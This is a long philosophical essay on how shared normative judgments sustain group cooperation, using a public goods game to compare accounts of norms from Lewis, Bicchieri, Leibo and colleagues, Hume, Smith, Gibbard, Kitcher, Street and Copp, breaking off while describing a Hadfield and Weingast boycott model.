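# How shared normative judgment sustains group cooperation

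## The problem of cooperation and what makes a judgment shared

Members of a group share a normative judgment when they consider an act acceptable or unacceptable, or at least behave as if they did, and expect one another to do the same. The judgment is normative because it concerns what people may do. Predicting that most neighbours will pay their dues is not a normative judgment, and neither is liking neighbours who pay. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long studied such judgments, largely because groups seem to need them to cooperate, and artificial intelligence researchers have recently begun studying them too.

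Four players hold 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to put into a common pot. A banker multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits the result equally among all four, including any who contributed nothing. Economists call this a public goods game. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 tokens to 128 and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each player receives 24. The fourth player also keeps her original 20, so she ends with 44.

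A player free-rides when she takes the benefit without contributing, and in this game she earns more by free-riding whatever the others do. If she puts in c tokens and the four players together put in T, she ends with 20 − c + 0.4T. Each token she contributes costs her 1 and returns 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because any one player can raise her payoff from 32 to 44 by contributing nothing. The only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, where a player who alone put in her 20 tokens would fall from 20 to 8. A cooperation problem is any situation like this one, in which all do better if all contribute but each does better by not contributing.

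A coordination problem looks similar to a cooperation problem but is much easier to solve. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and do not care which. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, because neither diner gains by going to the other one alone. They only need to find out where the other is going. In the public goods game, such information does not solve the problem, because a player who learns that the other three will contribute can get 44 tokens by contributing nothing.

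The arithmetic shows how large a temptation a norm has to overcome, here 12 tokens, but it does not predict what people will do. Players who know that they are anonymous and will play only once still routinely cooperate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). Researchers on the psychology of norms explain this by saying that the players have internalised norms, which means they have come to follow them for their own sake.

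Punishment is the obvious remedy. Suppose that players can see who contributed and can spend tokens on fines, with each token spent taking three from the target. A free-rider has 44 tokens and would have had 32 by contributing, so the fine must exceed 12 to make free-riding unprofitable. One contributor can impose a fine of 15 by spending 5 tokens. But she then finishes with 19, less than she started with, while the other two contributors keep their 24 and benefit from any cooperation her fine brings about in later rounds. Each of the three would therefore rather that another paid for the fine, which makes punishment itself a public good that people can free-ride on.

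The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes this second free-rider problem as a persistent difficulty for theories that explain norms by sanctions alone. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that "meta-norms" require people to punish offenders. The same problem then recurs, since somebody must punish those who fail to punish.

Sharing the cost of punishment deters free-riding only when other people judge the same act to be punishable and act on that judgment. If all three contributors spend 2 tokens each, the free-rider drops to 26 and no punisher falls below 22. If only two do, the free-rider ends with 32, exactly what he would have earned by contributing. If only one does, the free-rider ends with 38, so free-riding still pays and the punisher's 2 tokens are wasted. The need for shared judgment remains whatever experiments may show about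 how willing people are to punish at all.

### Conventions and common knowledge

The modern discussion of how people come to rely on one another in this way begins with the easier problem, coordination. In his book *Convention* (1969) the philosopher David Lewis considered a population whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention, on the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, if five things are true and are common knowledge among them:

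1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants conformity to be universal, provided that all but one, at least, conform;
5. there is some rival regularity, incompatible with this one, about which everyone would have felt the same.

Driving on the right is the usual example. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, since driving on the left would have worked as well. The fourth clause excludes cooperation problems. In the public goods game, a player does not want to contribute when the other three do, and when nobody contributes, each player would be glad if someone else did. No pattern of play in the game is therefore a convention in Lewis's sense.

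A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when each member knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows. If one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Formally, let Kᵢ(A) be the set of circumstances in which person i knows that A. First-level mutual knowledge, K¹(A), is the overlap of these sets for all members. Level m is the overlap of the sets Kᵢ(Kᵐ⁻¹(A)), in which each member knows that the level below holds. Common knowledge is the overlap of all the levels.

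An old puzzle shows how a public statement of what everybody already knows can change what people do. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped her face. Both diners already knew that someone was messy, and at the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, known the sauce was on her own face, and wiped it at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, they could not have reasoned this way, because neither knew that the other knew that anyone was messy.

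Lewis defined common knowledge in terms of reasons to believe, so his account doesn't require anyone to hold infinitely many beliefs. A public event gives everyone reason to believe that it happened, that everyone else has reason to believe so, and that some further fact holds. Anyone who wants to can work out the higher levels from these. Lewis later conceded that "common knowledge" was an unfortunate name, since what people have common reason to believe may be false. Other critics, including Ken Binmore and Richard Moore, attack the requirement itself, and theorists have developed weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, for cases where the strict kind seems unattainable. People at a village meeting may come close to strict common knowledge, but strangers across a nation keep conventions even though they probably don't.

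Common knowledge does not solve a cooperation problem by itself. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who would both bring in a full harvest if each helped the other. The farmer with the later crop expects that once she has helped her neighbour, he will have nothing more to gain from her and will not help in return. So neither helps, and both lose part of their crop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs this as a game in which cooperation fails because of what the farmers know about each other. She knows the payoffs and knows that he will act on them. For the two to cooperate, she would have to know something else, for instance that he thinks it wrong to take her help and not return it.

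Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks a convention acts against her own preferences and everyone else's, and other people will reproach or distrust her for it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this establishes only a tendency, and that people could follow a Lewis convention without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. She also thought Lewis's requirement of near-universal conformity was too strict, since a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes even though hardly any of them still send them.

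### Norms as expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built a definition for the harder problem in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She reserves the term "social norm" for situations that mix a conflict of interest with a possible joint gain, as the public goods game does. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it provided that they have two kinds of expectation:

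- *Empirical expectations*: they believe that enough other people follow the rule.
- *Normative expectations*: they believe that enough other people expect them to follow it. Some members also need to believe that these people want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

The preference to follow a norm is conditional on what others do, which separates norms from private morality. Someone who would contribute whatever the others did is following a principle of her own. How many others are enough varies from person to person, and the norm influences each person when she believes her own threshold has been reached.

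For Bicchieri, a norm exists if enough people have the conditional preference, but they follow it only if they also have the expectations. She illustrates the difference with the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and reciprocity. Turnbull reported that they hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone with whom they would have to share, and mended leaking roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would later have to reciprocate. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have missed the norm, even though it explains why the Ik avoided one another in these ways.

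Her central claim is that a norm turns a cooperation problem into a coordination problem. In the two-person version of the game, a player who cares only about tokens most prefers to hold back while the other contributes, and next prefers that both contribute. A player who follows the norm ranks mutual contribution first, mutual refusal second, free-riding third and being the only contributor last. (A benevolent person would reverse the last two, preferring being cheated to cheating.) If both players follow the norm, the game has two equilibria, as the dinner problem did, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose, for illustration, that the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the norm-follower, and that she thinks the other player will contribute with probability p. Contributing is then worth 4p + (1 − p) to her, and holding back is worth 2p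 + 3(1 − p), so she should contribute if p is above one half. If p is below one half, she keeps her tokens, even though she respects the norm just as much.

Bicchieri's conditions concern what people believe about one another and do not require anyone to actually approve of the rule. Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood included approval in their 2013 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. They define a principle as a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know that this is so.

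### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

A third approach starts from how people sanction one another. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines behaviour as normative when a generically conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Each term in this definition has a technical sense.

They define a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A person is sensitive to convention if replacing his memories of one act with memories of another would make him more likely to do the other. This definition is looser than Lewis's because it does not involve preferences. A convention is generic when it holds among a large group of people who are mostly strangers, unlike one family's way of celebrating birthdays. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness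 with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), defines sanctions as "utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval". Sanctions work partly by influencing bystanders. If someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears of it and so is not punished, but the friend learns something about what prime ministers may do.

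A norm exists only when a large enough share of the population sorts acts into appropriate and inappropriate in mutually coherent ways, and does so by convention. This definition does not explain how a group arrives at its classification, and it leaves out private opinions and payoffs. Leibo and colleagues count the omission of payoffs as an advantage over game theory, where the modeller has to choose the numbers and a small change in their ordering can reverse the result. Their complaint has some force, because in the public goods game, if the multiplier were above 4, each contributed token would return more than one token to its contributor and the problem would vanish.

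They also claim that their theory, which models a person as a language model completing the pattern "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", is simpler than its rivals. This is harder to accept, because the theory starts by assuming a network that has already absorbed a whole culture. The definition of normative behaviour does not depend on this claim. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, criticizes the individualist starting point on different grounds, arguing that theories such as Bicchieri's wrongly give individuals' attitudes and preferences priority over the norms themselves.

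### Three test cases

These definitions agree about ordinary norms, where people approve of the rule, keep it, know that others do too and scold those who do not. They come apart when one of these elements is missing. Take a group with a rule that everyone should pay into the pot. Lewis's definition does not apply, because the underlying game is a cooperation problem. The others give these verdicts:

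| Case | Bicchieri | Brennan and colleagues | Leibo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disapprove of free-riding, but none knows that the others do | At most a norm that nobody follows | No norm | No norm |
| All pay in, but none approves of the rule | Norm | No norm | Norm, if people still rebuke or praise one another |
| All condemn free-riding in words, but none would act against it | Norm, followed only if people see others paying | Norm | Norm, if the words affect conduct |

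In a case of secret disapproval, every member thinks free-riding is wrong but believes she is the only one who does. Members hold the attitudes that Brennan and colleagues require for a norm, but they do not know that others hold them too. Nobody has voiced disapproval, so there is no pattern of sanctioning either. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist without being followed, so this group has one if its members know of the rule, perhaps from a time when people followed it, and would follow it if they expected others to.

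The result for cooperation is the same on every definition. Members of a group may earn 20 tokens each even if they all condemn free-riding. An announcement could do for them what the cook's did for the diners, and it would take almost no effort, but it might not be enough. Learning that others disapprove gives people normative expectations, but on Bicchieri's account they must also believe that others will pay.

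In *reluctant compliance*, everyone follows the rule but privately thinks it pointless. Bicchieri's example is a community where women wear the veil although most of them dislike it. Each woman believes that enough other people think she ought to wear it. She sees the others wearing it and may take this as a sign of their conviction, so she wears it too, which helps mislead her neighbours. All of Bicchieri's conditions for a norm hold, because the beliefs about other people that they require need not be true. Brennan and colleagues must deny that this is a norm, since hardly anyone has the supporting attitude and so nobody can know that it is widely shared. That seems wrong if a definition is meant to explain conduct, because each woman is under real pressure and acts on it.

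In the public goods game, such a group of reluctant cooperators earns the full 32 tokens each, as much as a group of sincere believers. If someone published an honest survey of opinion, the believers would carry on, but the reluctant group might stop cooperating within a week. Whether that is a loss depends on the rule, since people can misjudge one another's opinions of harmful rules as well as useful ones.

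*Idle condemnation.* In another of Bicchieri's examples, many people in some countries sincerely condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet it is widespread and tolerated. Brennan and colleagues have to call the prohibition a norm, provided that people know of one another's attitudes. Bicchieri holds that social norms may be entirely unenforced, and that whether people follow them depends on what they see others doing. If they see bribes changing hands every day, they lack the empirical expectation that others will comply, and a norm against bribery may exist without anyone following it. If they see officials refusing bribes, the same unenforced norm could hold.

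Leibo and colleagues count verbal condemnation as a sanction, so on their account the case as described can hardly arise. But they also require that a sanction change what people are likely to do, and they hold that listeners learn from experience what an expression of disapproval means. If everyone denounces bribery over dinner and pays bribes the next morning, people learn to disregard the denunciations, which then stop being sanctions. In the public goods game, a free-rider gains 12 tokens, so reproach will change his behavior only if he would give up at least that many to avoid it.

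Verbal criticism is the easiest punishment to carry out, so a group in which it is enough to keep people cooperating has nearly escaped the second free-rider problem. Where criticism is not enough, another public declaration against bribery adds nothing, because people already know that everyone condemns bribery but have no reason to expect others to stop paying bribes.

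## Why people adjust their judgments to one another

People can agree that free-riding is wrong and still disagree about who is doing it. Suppose one of the four players in the public goods game loses 10 of her 20 tokens before the round starts and puts in the 10 she has left. The other three put in 20 each. The pot grows from 70 tokens to 112, and everyone finishes with 28 instead of the usual 32. She thinks she has given everything she had. The others may think she gave half of what she owed and made each of them 4 tokens poorer. If they fine her, she will think the fine is unjust and may well fine them back.

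So before these players can punish free-riders together, they have to judge a case like hers the same way, even though each sees it from a different position. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have tried to explain how people do this.

### Correcting for one's own position

David Hume, writing in 1740, traced moral approval to sympathy, the tendency to pick up other people's pleasures and pains. Sympathy is stronger for friends than for strangers and for compatriots than for foreigners, yet people in England admire the same qualities in someone living in China as in a neighbour. Hume answered this objection by arguing that people correct for their position, much as they know that a beautiful face is no less beautiful at twenty paces. A man may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for the Roman Marcus Brutus, but he does not call the servant the better man, because he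 knows he would admire Brutus far more if they had met.

People stand in different relations to one another, and these relations keep changing as strangers become friends. Hume argued that people could never converse on reasonable terms if each of them praised and blamed only from his own position. So they settle on a common viewpoint, that of the people who have dealings with the person they are judging. Hume chose it because the interests of that person and those around him are the only ones that look the same to every observer. The players in the example would stop asking what the small contribution cost each of them and ask what it is like for anyone to play with someone who gives all she has left.

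According to Hume, experience teaches people to correct their feelings, or at least their language when the feelings are stubborn. He thought people rarely love heartily what lies far away, or forgive someone who opposes their interests, however justified the opposition. His account therefore explains how people come to agree in what they say, which is enough for conversation, but people who agree in condemning bribery may still pay bribes.

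Hume observed that an act of generosity does good by itself, but a single just act can do harm, as when judges take from a poor man to give to a rich one. Justice does good through the whole scheme of rules, and only if people generally follow it. In cooperation, someone who takes up the common viewpoint therefore has to consider the rule as well as the case, and two people can do this sincerely and still disagree about how many exceptions the rule should have. The players might all set aside their own losses and still not know whether "everyone puts in 20" should apply to someone who has only 10.

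Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, gave the corrected judgment more power over conduct. He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life and sleeps soundly, whereas the prospect of losing his little finger tomorrow would keep him awake. Yet the idea of sacrificing a hundred million people to save the finger would horrify him. Smith attributed this horror to conscience, which he described as an impartial spectator within each person. Benevolence can't explain it, since it was too weak to disturb the man's sleep.

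People acquire this spectator from one another. Smith thought that someone who grew up alone would not wonder whether his conduct was proper or his face handsome, because he would have no mirror for either. In society, other people's faces serve as that mirror. He first judges them, then discovers that they judge him, and begins to look at his own conduct as they would. Eventually he can ask how a fair and well-informed observer would see it, even when none is present.

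This allows Smith to separate being blamed from being blameworthy. People dread both blame and deserving it. Smith saw that a society needs the second feeling because a person who wanted only approval would have reason to hide his vices but no reason to give them up. A player who could secretly keep her tokens and leave with 44 need not fear blame, but she may still dread deserving it. Smith's evidence was that murderers whom nobody suspected have sometimes confessed. However, nobody hears about the murderers who kept quiet, and Smith himself admitted that habitual offenders feel little shame.

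Smith is more convincing about when people defer to others. He claimed that the less sure we are of our own judgment, the more other people's opinions matter to us. Poets can never be sure that a poem is good, so criticism torments them, and Racine resolved to stop writing for the stage after *Phèdre* was poorly received. Mathematicians are less troubled by criticism because they can prove that they are right. Smith had heard that the public neglected Newton's *Principia* for years, and he doubted that this disturbed Newton for even a quarter of an hour. If moral questions are more like poetry than like proofs, people will adjust to one another most in cases such as the 10-token contribution, where no one can prove which answer is right.

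People may also adjust when they shouldn't. Smith described conscience as a higher court to which a person can appeal against his neighbours' verdict. But when everyone around him loudly condemns him, his conscience acquits him only "with fear and hesitation". Smith's example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse had broken on the wheel for murdering his son. With his last breath, Calas seemed to protest less against the cruelty of the punishment than against the disgrace. Smith could offer people in his position only the hope that God would judge them correctly. He was probably right that conscience is limited in this way, since a conscience that began as a copy of other people's reactions is unlikely to withstand all of them easily at once.

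### What discussion does

Hume and Smith took it for granted that people talk about one another's conduct. But in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard asked why a species would spend so much time discussing how to act and feel. In *On the Importance of Conversation*, a critical notice of the book, Morris (1993) highlights its claim that people use conversation to work out how to live, and how to feel about their own lives and other people's, as well as to exchange information.

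Gibbard distinguished two ways a norm can govern someone. A person accepts a norm if she would avow it in free discussion and stand by it. She is in the grip of a norm if it directs her behaviour whether or not she would defend it. According to Birch's abstract for *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Gibbard thought acceptance depends on language and is unique to humans, while a dog can be in the grip of a norm.

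Gibbard illustrated the difference between accepting a norm and being in its grip with Stanley Milgram's (1963) experiments on obedience. An experimenter ordered volunteers to give a victim electric shocks, using a machine that only simulated them. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* described this as setting authority against the volunteers' strongest moral convictions about hurting people. Many kept pressing the switches in obvious distress. On Gibbard's reading, they accepted that avoiding serious harm to a stranger matters more than being cooperative, and would have said so if asked outside the laboratory, but during the experiment they were in the grip of norms of politeness and of doing one's part.

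Some volunteers may instead have accepted, during the session, that a scientist running an experiment knows best. To find out, one would need to know what they would have said mid-session to someone other than the experimenter. Birch also suggests that being in the grip of a norm can involve anything from bare motivational tendencies to much more sophisticated ways of guiding action. The distinction matters for cooperation because argument can change the norms people accept, but may have no effect on norms they are merely in the grip of.

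In Gibbard's account, discussion changes what people accept in several steps, starting with avowal, or openly stating a judgment. In the case of the player with 10 tokens, one of the contributors says that anyone who puts in less than 20 is cheating. The others now know what he will resent, and they can hold him to that standard. People also avow judgments about absent and imaginary cases, so they can settle many questions before anyone's tokens are at stake.

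People then influence one another, because they tend to move towards the judgments that those around them avow. If the other two contributors agree, all three grow more confident, and the unlucky player begins to wonder whether she did owe more. This can happen even if she isn't afraid of them, because in Gibbard's view people are disposed to let one another's avowals sway them.

People also demand consistency from one another. Without that demand, the group would end up agreeing with whoever spoke first and loudest. The unlucky player asks her accuser whether he was cheating last month, when he lost half his tokens and put in the rest. He has to withdraw the charge, accept that it applies to him too, or point to a difference between the cases that the others will take seriously. Whichever he does, a complaint about one person becomes a rule that covers several. The rule may be harsh, since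 he may reply that he was indeed cheating. But the players now know in advance what will make the others angry, which they could not know if everyone changed standards from case to case.

Agreeing on a rule would achieve little if people's feelings did not respond to it. Gibbard thinks they do, though imperfectly. *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard, 2006), a set of lectures, gives the example of a man who feels a flash of resentment when someone takes the piece of cake he had been hoping for. He reflects that she had as much right to it as he did, and the resentment may subside. If it doesn't and he complains, the others present may correct him. If he still acts on his resentment, he may suffer socially. Gibbard speculates that such social penalties, over many generations, favoured people whose emotions respond to judgments about what is warranted.

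Guilt and anger are the emotions that matter most, because guilt can soothe anger. Anger inclines people to punish, while guilt inclines the offender to apologise or make amends. A quarrel ends quickly when the offender feels guilty about the very acts that anger other people, but it grows when she feels no guilt, because she resists a punishment she thinks she has not earned. Gibbard proposes that to think an act wrong is, roughly, to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in everyone else. On this view, people who agree about which acts are wrong have matched the two emotions before any offence occurs. The quarrel over the 10 tokens would end if the contributors stopped being angry, or if the unlucky player came to feel guilty and promised to pay in the missing 10 later.

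Gibbard acknowledges that much of this is conjecture. In *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* (2022), a volume of essays on Gibbard's work, the philosopher Simon Blackburn doubts that people need a distinct system of normative control. He argues, along Humean lines, that people worry about whether all sorts of their reactions are justified, and that the self-consciousness of a social animal explains this well enough. If Blackburn is right, discussion could still go through the steps Gibbard describes without such a system.

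Gibbard opens his lectures with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people mostly jump to moral conclusions by emotional intuition and then reason like lawyers defending a case. If so, it is hard to see why a demand for consistency would change anyone's mind. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggest an answer in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They argue that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves to others and to persuade them, and that people tend to be biased and lazy in producing their own reasons but examine other people's much more carefully. Lawyerly reasoning therefore does less damage when someone argues the other side. The accuser was not going to bring up his own loss last month, but the player he accused remembered it. If the three contributors had discussed the matter without her, they would probably have given one another arguments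 for a bigger fine.

### Two other accounts of what moral judgment is for

Gibbard thinks people need to agree because their emotions would otherwise clash. The philosopher Philip Kitcher instead treats ethics, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), as a social technology that people invented and have kept revising to remedy failures of altruism. He supposes that our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in small groups, but not reliably enough to live in them peacefully, and that they spent much of their time reconciling after quarrels. They worked out rules together and learned to apply them to themselves, which made up for some of the missing concern. On this view, the players need a common standard because each cares too little about what the others lose.

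When two people fight, others often have to take sides. In *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013), the psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban compare three ways of choosing. If ten bystanders all back their own friends, they may split five against five and turn a small fight into a large one. If they all back the stronger fighter, the fight is short, but they have helped to create a tyrant. If they all side against whoever committed an act that everyone recognises as wrong, they end up on the same side, and no one can always count on their support. DeScioli and Kurzban argue that moral judgment evolved to help bystanders choose sides in this third way.

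Which acts count as wrong hardly matters for taking sides, as long as everyone uses the same list of wrongs and can tell from it who is in the wrong in most disputes. Bystanders who want to end up on the same side are in much the same position as the two people choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's. Kitcher's rules have to do more than coordinate people, because a rule that everyone knows remedies nothing if it meets nobody's needs.

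Both accounts predict that people will condemn theft and free-riding, so evidence that they do cannot favor either one. Useless rules don't settle the question either. They seem to favor DeScioli and Kurzban, but Kitcher can explain any of them as a breakdown of the technology, for instance where a powerful few have taken over the discussion. An experiment that varied the two supposed causes separately would be more informative. Participants could read about an act that leaves someone worse off, while the experimenters varied how much she loses and what participants believe other bystanders will say about it. The results would support DeScioli and Kurzban if judgments followed the bystanders' expected opinion while the loss stayed the same, and did so most when participants had to take a side in public. They would support Kitcher if judgments followed the size of the loss, even in private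 and with no dispute expected.

Many people condemn killing one person to save five, so their moral judgments don't depend only on consequences. DeScioli and Kurzban can explain this, since bystanders will recognise a forbidden act more easily than they will agree on whether an act's benefits outweigh its harms. Kitcher can reply that selfish people calculate in their own favour, so a flat prohibition may restrain them better than an instruction to do whatever is best. Even a clear experimental result would only show what moral judgment does for people now, while both accounts also try to explain why it arose.

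The side-taking account explains more directly than Kitcher's why people adjust their judgments to one another, because a bystander who judges differently from everyone else ends up on the losing side whatever the merits of her view. Kitcher's account better explains why so many of the judgments people converge on concern someone's needs. Both accounts could be partly right.

### Whether a function gives a judgment authority

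Even if one of these accounts is correct, and people judge alike because doing so prevents quarrels, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do what the judgments require. For example, children may have a better afternoon if they keep the rules of their treehouse, but as McPherson and Plunkett (2024) observe, many people feel that such rules differ in importance from moral ones.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) raised a harder problem for realism, the view that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Natural selection has heavily influenced what people value. If that influence had no relation to the moral truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence if people's judgments came close to it. A realist may answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth, but must then explain how grasping it helped them. Street thinks a better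 explanation is that certain judgments led people to behave in ways that left more descendants, whether or not the judgments were true.

The coordinating function further weakens the realist's position, because the need to coordinate gives no reason to expect people to converge on moral truths. Groups suffer when their members disagree about fair shares, but agreeing on the wrong answer doesn't harm coordination. This differs from a shared mistake about a physical danger, such as believing that there is no lion in the long grass when there is one, which will get someone killed. If all four players wrongly believe that the unlucky one owed 20 tokens, she feels guilty and promises to make up the difference, and the quarrel ends.

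Gibbard's evolutionary account does not show that there are no normative facts. As Morris notes, Gibbard granted that if such facts existed, an ability to grasp and communicate them would coordinate people equally well. A realist can therefore accept his whole account, but she needs a separate reason to believe in normative facts, because the account works without them.

Gibbard's own reply is expressivism, the view that a moral judgment expresses a state of mind, such as accepting a norm, rather than describing a moral fact. By the time of his lectures, he compared this state to a plan. People can't choose what to feel, but someone who judges that resentment would be unwarranted is in much the same state as someone who plans not to resent. A complete biological account of a woman who helps a stranger would include her conclusion that she ought to help him, but not any fact that her conclusion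 was correct. Gibbard does not regard this as an omission, because she had to decide what to do, which is not a scientific question.

If Gibbard is right, Street's coincidence does not arise in its original form, because people's judgments have no independent facts to match. But people still rely on intuitions to answer moral questions, and Gibbard asks why anyone should put any stock in them. He also holds that questions about what to believe are questions of "ought", so deciding whether to trust an intuition is another normative judgment. Someone who learns that she has an intuition only because her ancestors needed to agree might reasonably decide to trust it less.

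Accounts that tie morality to agreement also have trouble with the lone reformer. If everyone in a town except one woman thinks it acceptable to sell the children of debtors, and "wrong" means "contrary to the norms of this town", then she is mistaken by definition when she calls the sales wrong. That is absurd, because the definition would settle the very question she and the town are arguing about. Gibbard avoids this result by treating her as expressing a norm that she accepts for everyone, including people who accept a different one, rather than reporting what her neighbours accept. Smith's distinction also allows for the town to blame her without her being blameworthy.

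It is less clear that Gibbard can explain how two people disagree about what someone should do. On his later view, to judge that Mary should leave her marriage is to plan to leave if one were Mary. Ayars (2021), in *Deciding for Others*, objects that if one friend judges that Mary should leave and another denies it, each has a plan only for what he or she would do in Mary's position, so the two plans are compatible. They would conflict if one person held both, but Ayars replies that the same is true of "I'm happy" and "I'm not", and two people who say these things do not disagree. She proposes instead that the judgment is a decision made on Mary's behalf, which works properly when it guides Mary.

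Ayars limits her argument to what people should do all things considered, but it seems to apply to moral judgments too. If the reformer plans to resent people who sell children and her neighbours plan not to, each side can carry out its own plan. That is a serious problem for Gibbard, whose explanation of discussion depends on people feeling that they must resolve their differences. In 1990 he held that a speaker who avows a norm also demands that her hearers accept it. This explains why the difference is uncomfortable, but not why the two sides can't both be right.

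The philosopher David Copp takes the opposite course and grounds moral truth in the function itself. *Social Glue and Norms of Sociality* (Copp 2015) begins with what he calls the problem of sociality. People need to live in societies to meet their needs and achieve what they value, but discord and conflict keep undermining the cooperation this takes. A moral code has currency in a society when its members widely subscribe to it, which for Copp means that they intend to conform to it and are disposed to feel bad if they fail. The ideal code is the one whose currency would do most to ease the problem of sociality. To a first approximation, an act is morally required if and only if, and because, the ideal code requires it.

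On this account the reformer can be right while everyone around her is wrong, since a town's code may not be the one that would serve it best. Evidence could also help settle the quarrel about the 10 tokens. "Give whatever you have left" insures the players against bad luck, but it tempts them to hide tokens and claim a loss. "Always give 20" removes that temptation, but the unlucky player can't obey it. The better rule for sustaining cooperation among four such players depends on how often they suffer losses and how easily they can fake them. Copp's view also weakens Street's objection, because a group that agrees on the wrong code cooperates less well than it could. Kitcher's view is similar. He counts a rule as true if it enters ethical practice as an improvement and would survive all further improvements.

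Copp's central premise is that the code that would best ease the problem determines what is morally true. In this paper he assumes the premise and says that arguing for it would take him too far afield. A critic can accept everything he says about which codes work and still ask why people ought to follow a code that works. And if the only standard is how well the code serves a society, some reformers still look mistaken by definition, such as someone who says that her society should make sacrifices for foreigners even if this somewhat weakens cooperation at home.

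Copp distinguishes moral requirements from those of "self-grounded rationality", which concern how well a person lives by her own values. A free-rider who cares only about tokens, keeps her 20 and leaves with 44 has done something morally wrong if the ideal code tells her to contribute, though she may have done very well by her own values. Copp can truthfully say that she ought to have contributed, but that fact gives her no motive to contribute unless she already cares about morality or the other players.

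## How a group settles which acts count as wrong

In the public goods game, each player can spend 2 tokens to take 6 from a free-rider, who gains 12 by free-riding. Three players who do this can deter him, but two only cancel his gain. Suppose all four players think free-riding is wrong, and each is willing to spend the 2 tokens whenever another player free-rides.

Suppose the free-rider has an excuse for keeping his 20 tokens. Of the other three players, Ann excuses people only for illness, Ben only for having been cheated by another player, and Carla only for other work they have done for the group, such as mending its fence. Whichever of these excuses he offers, two of the three will reject it, so he would lose a vote. But the third won't help fine him, and the fine from the other two only cancels his gain. If keeping his tokens gained him 13 instead, free-riding would pay whenever he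 had an excuse, so he would soon make sure he always had one.

He may not know who accepts which excuse. If each of the three has the same probability q of judging his act wrong, the fine averages 18q tokens, which exceeds 12 only if q is above two thirds.

The three need a single list of excuses. They were all willing to punish already, so making them angrier at free-riders would not help. If they all accept illness and nothing else, all three will punish anyone who offers a different excuse. A list with only Ben's excuse on it would also work, as would an empty list. But if the group adopts Ann's list, Ben will sometimes have to spend 2 tokens fining someone he considers innocent, and he needs a reason to do that.

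### A boycott that needs everyone

In *What is Law?* (2012), Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Weingast, a political scientist, modeled people in Ben's position. A seller deals with two buyers, A and B, in each of an endless series of periods. Each buyer pays a price P in advance for goods worth V to her. Now and then the seller gets a chance to save a cost c by doing something differently, such as using a slower delivery service. Sometimes this makes the goods worthless to the buyer, who then considers herself cheated.

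Whether she does depends on her own circumstances. Most manufacturers may be content if parts arrive within four days of the agreed date, but one that keeps no stock may need them on the day. Hadfield and Weingast call a buyer's private way of judging such things her "idiosyncratic logic", and assume that neither the seller nor the other buyer can work it out at reasonable cost. They also assume that no court can force the seller to do anything, the buyers cannot set up their own enforcement agency, and neither buyer cares what happens to the other. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for one period, which also costs her that period's profit.

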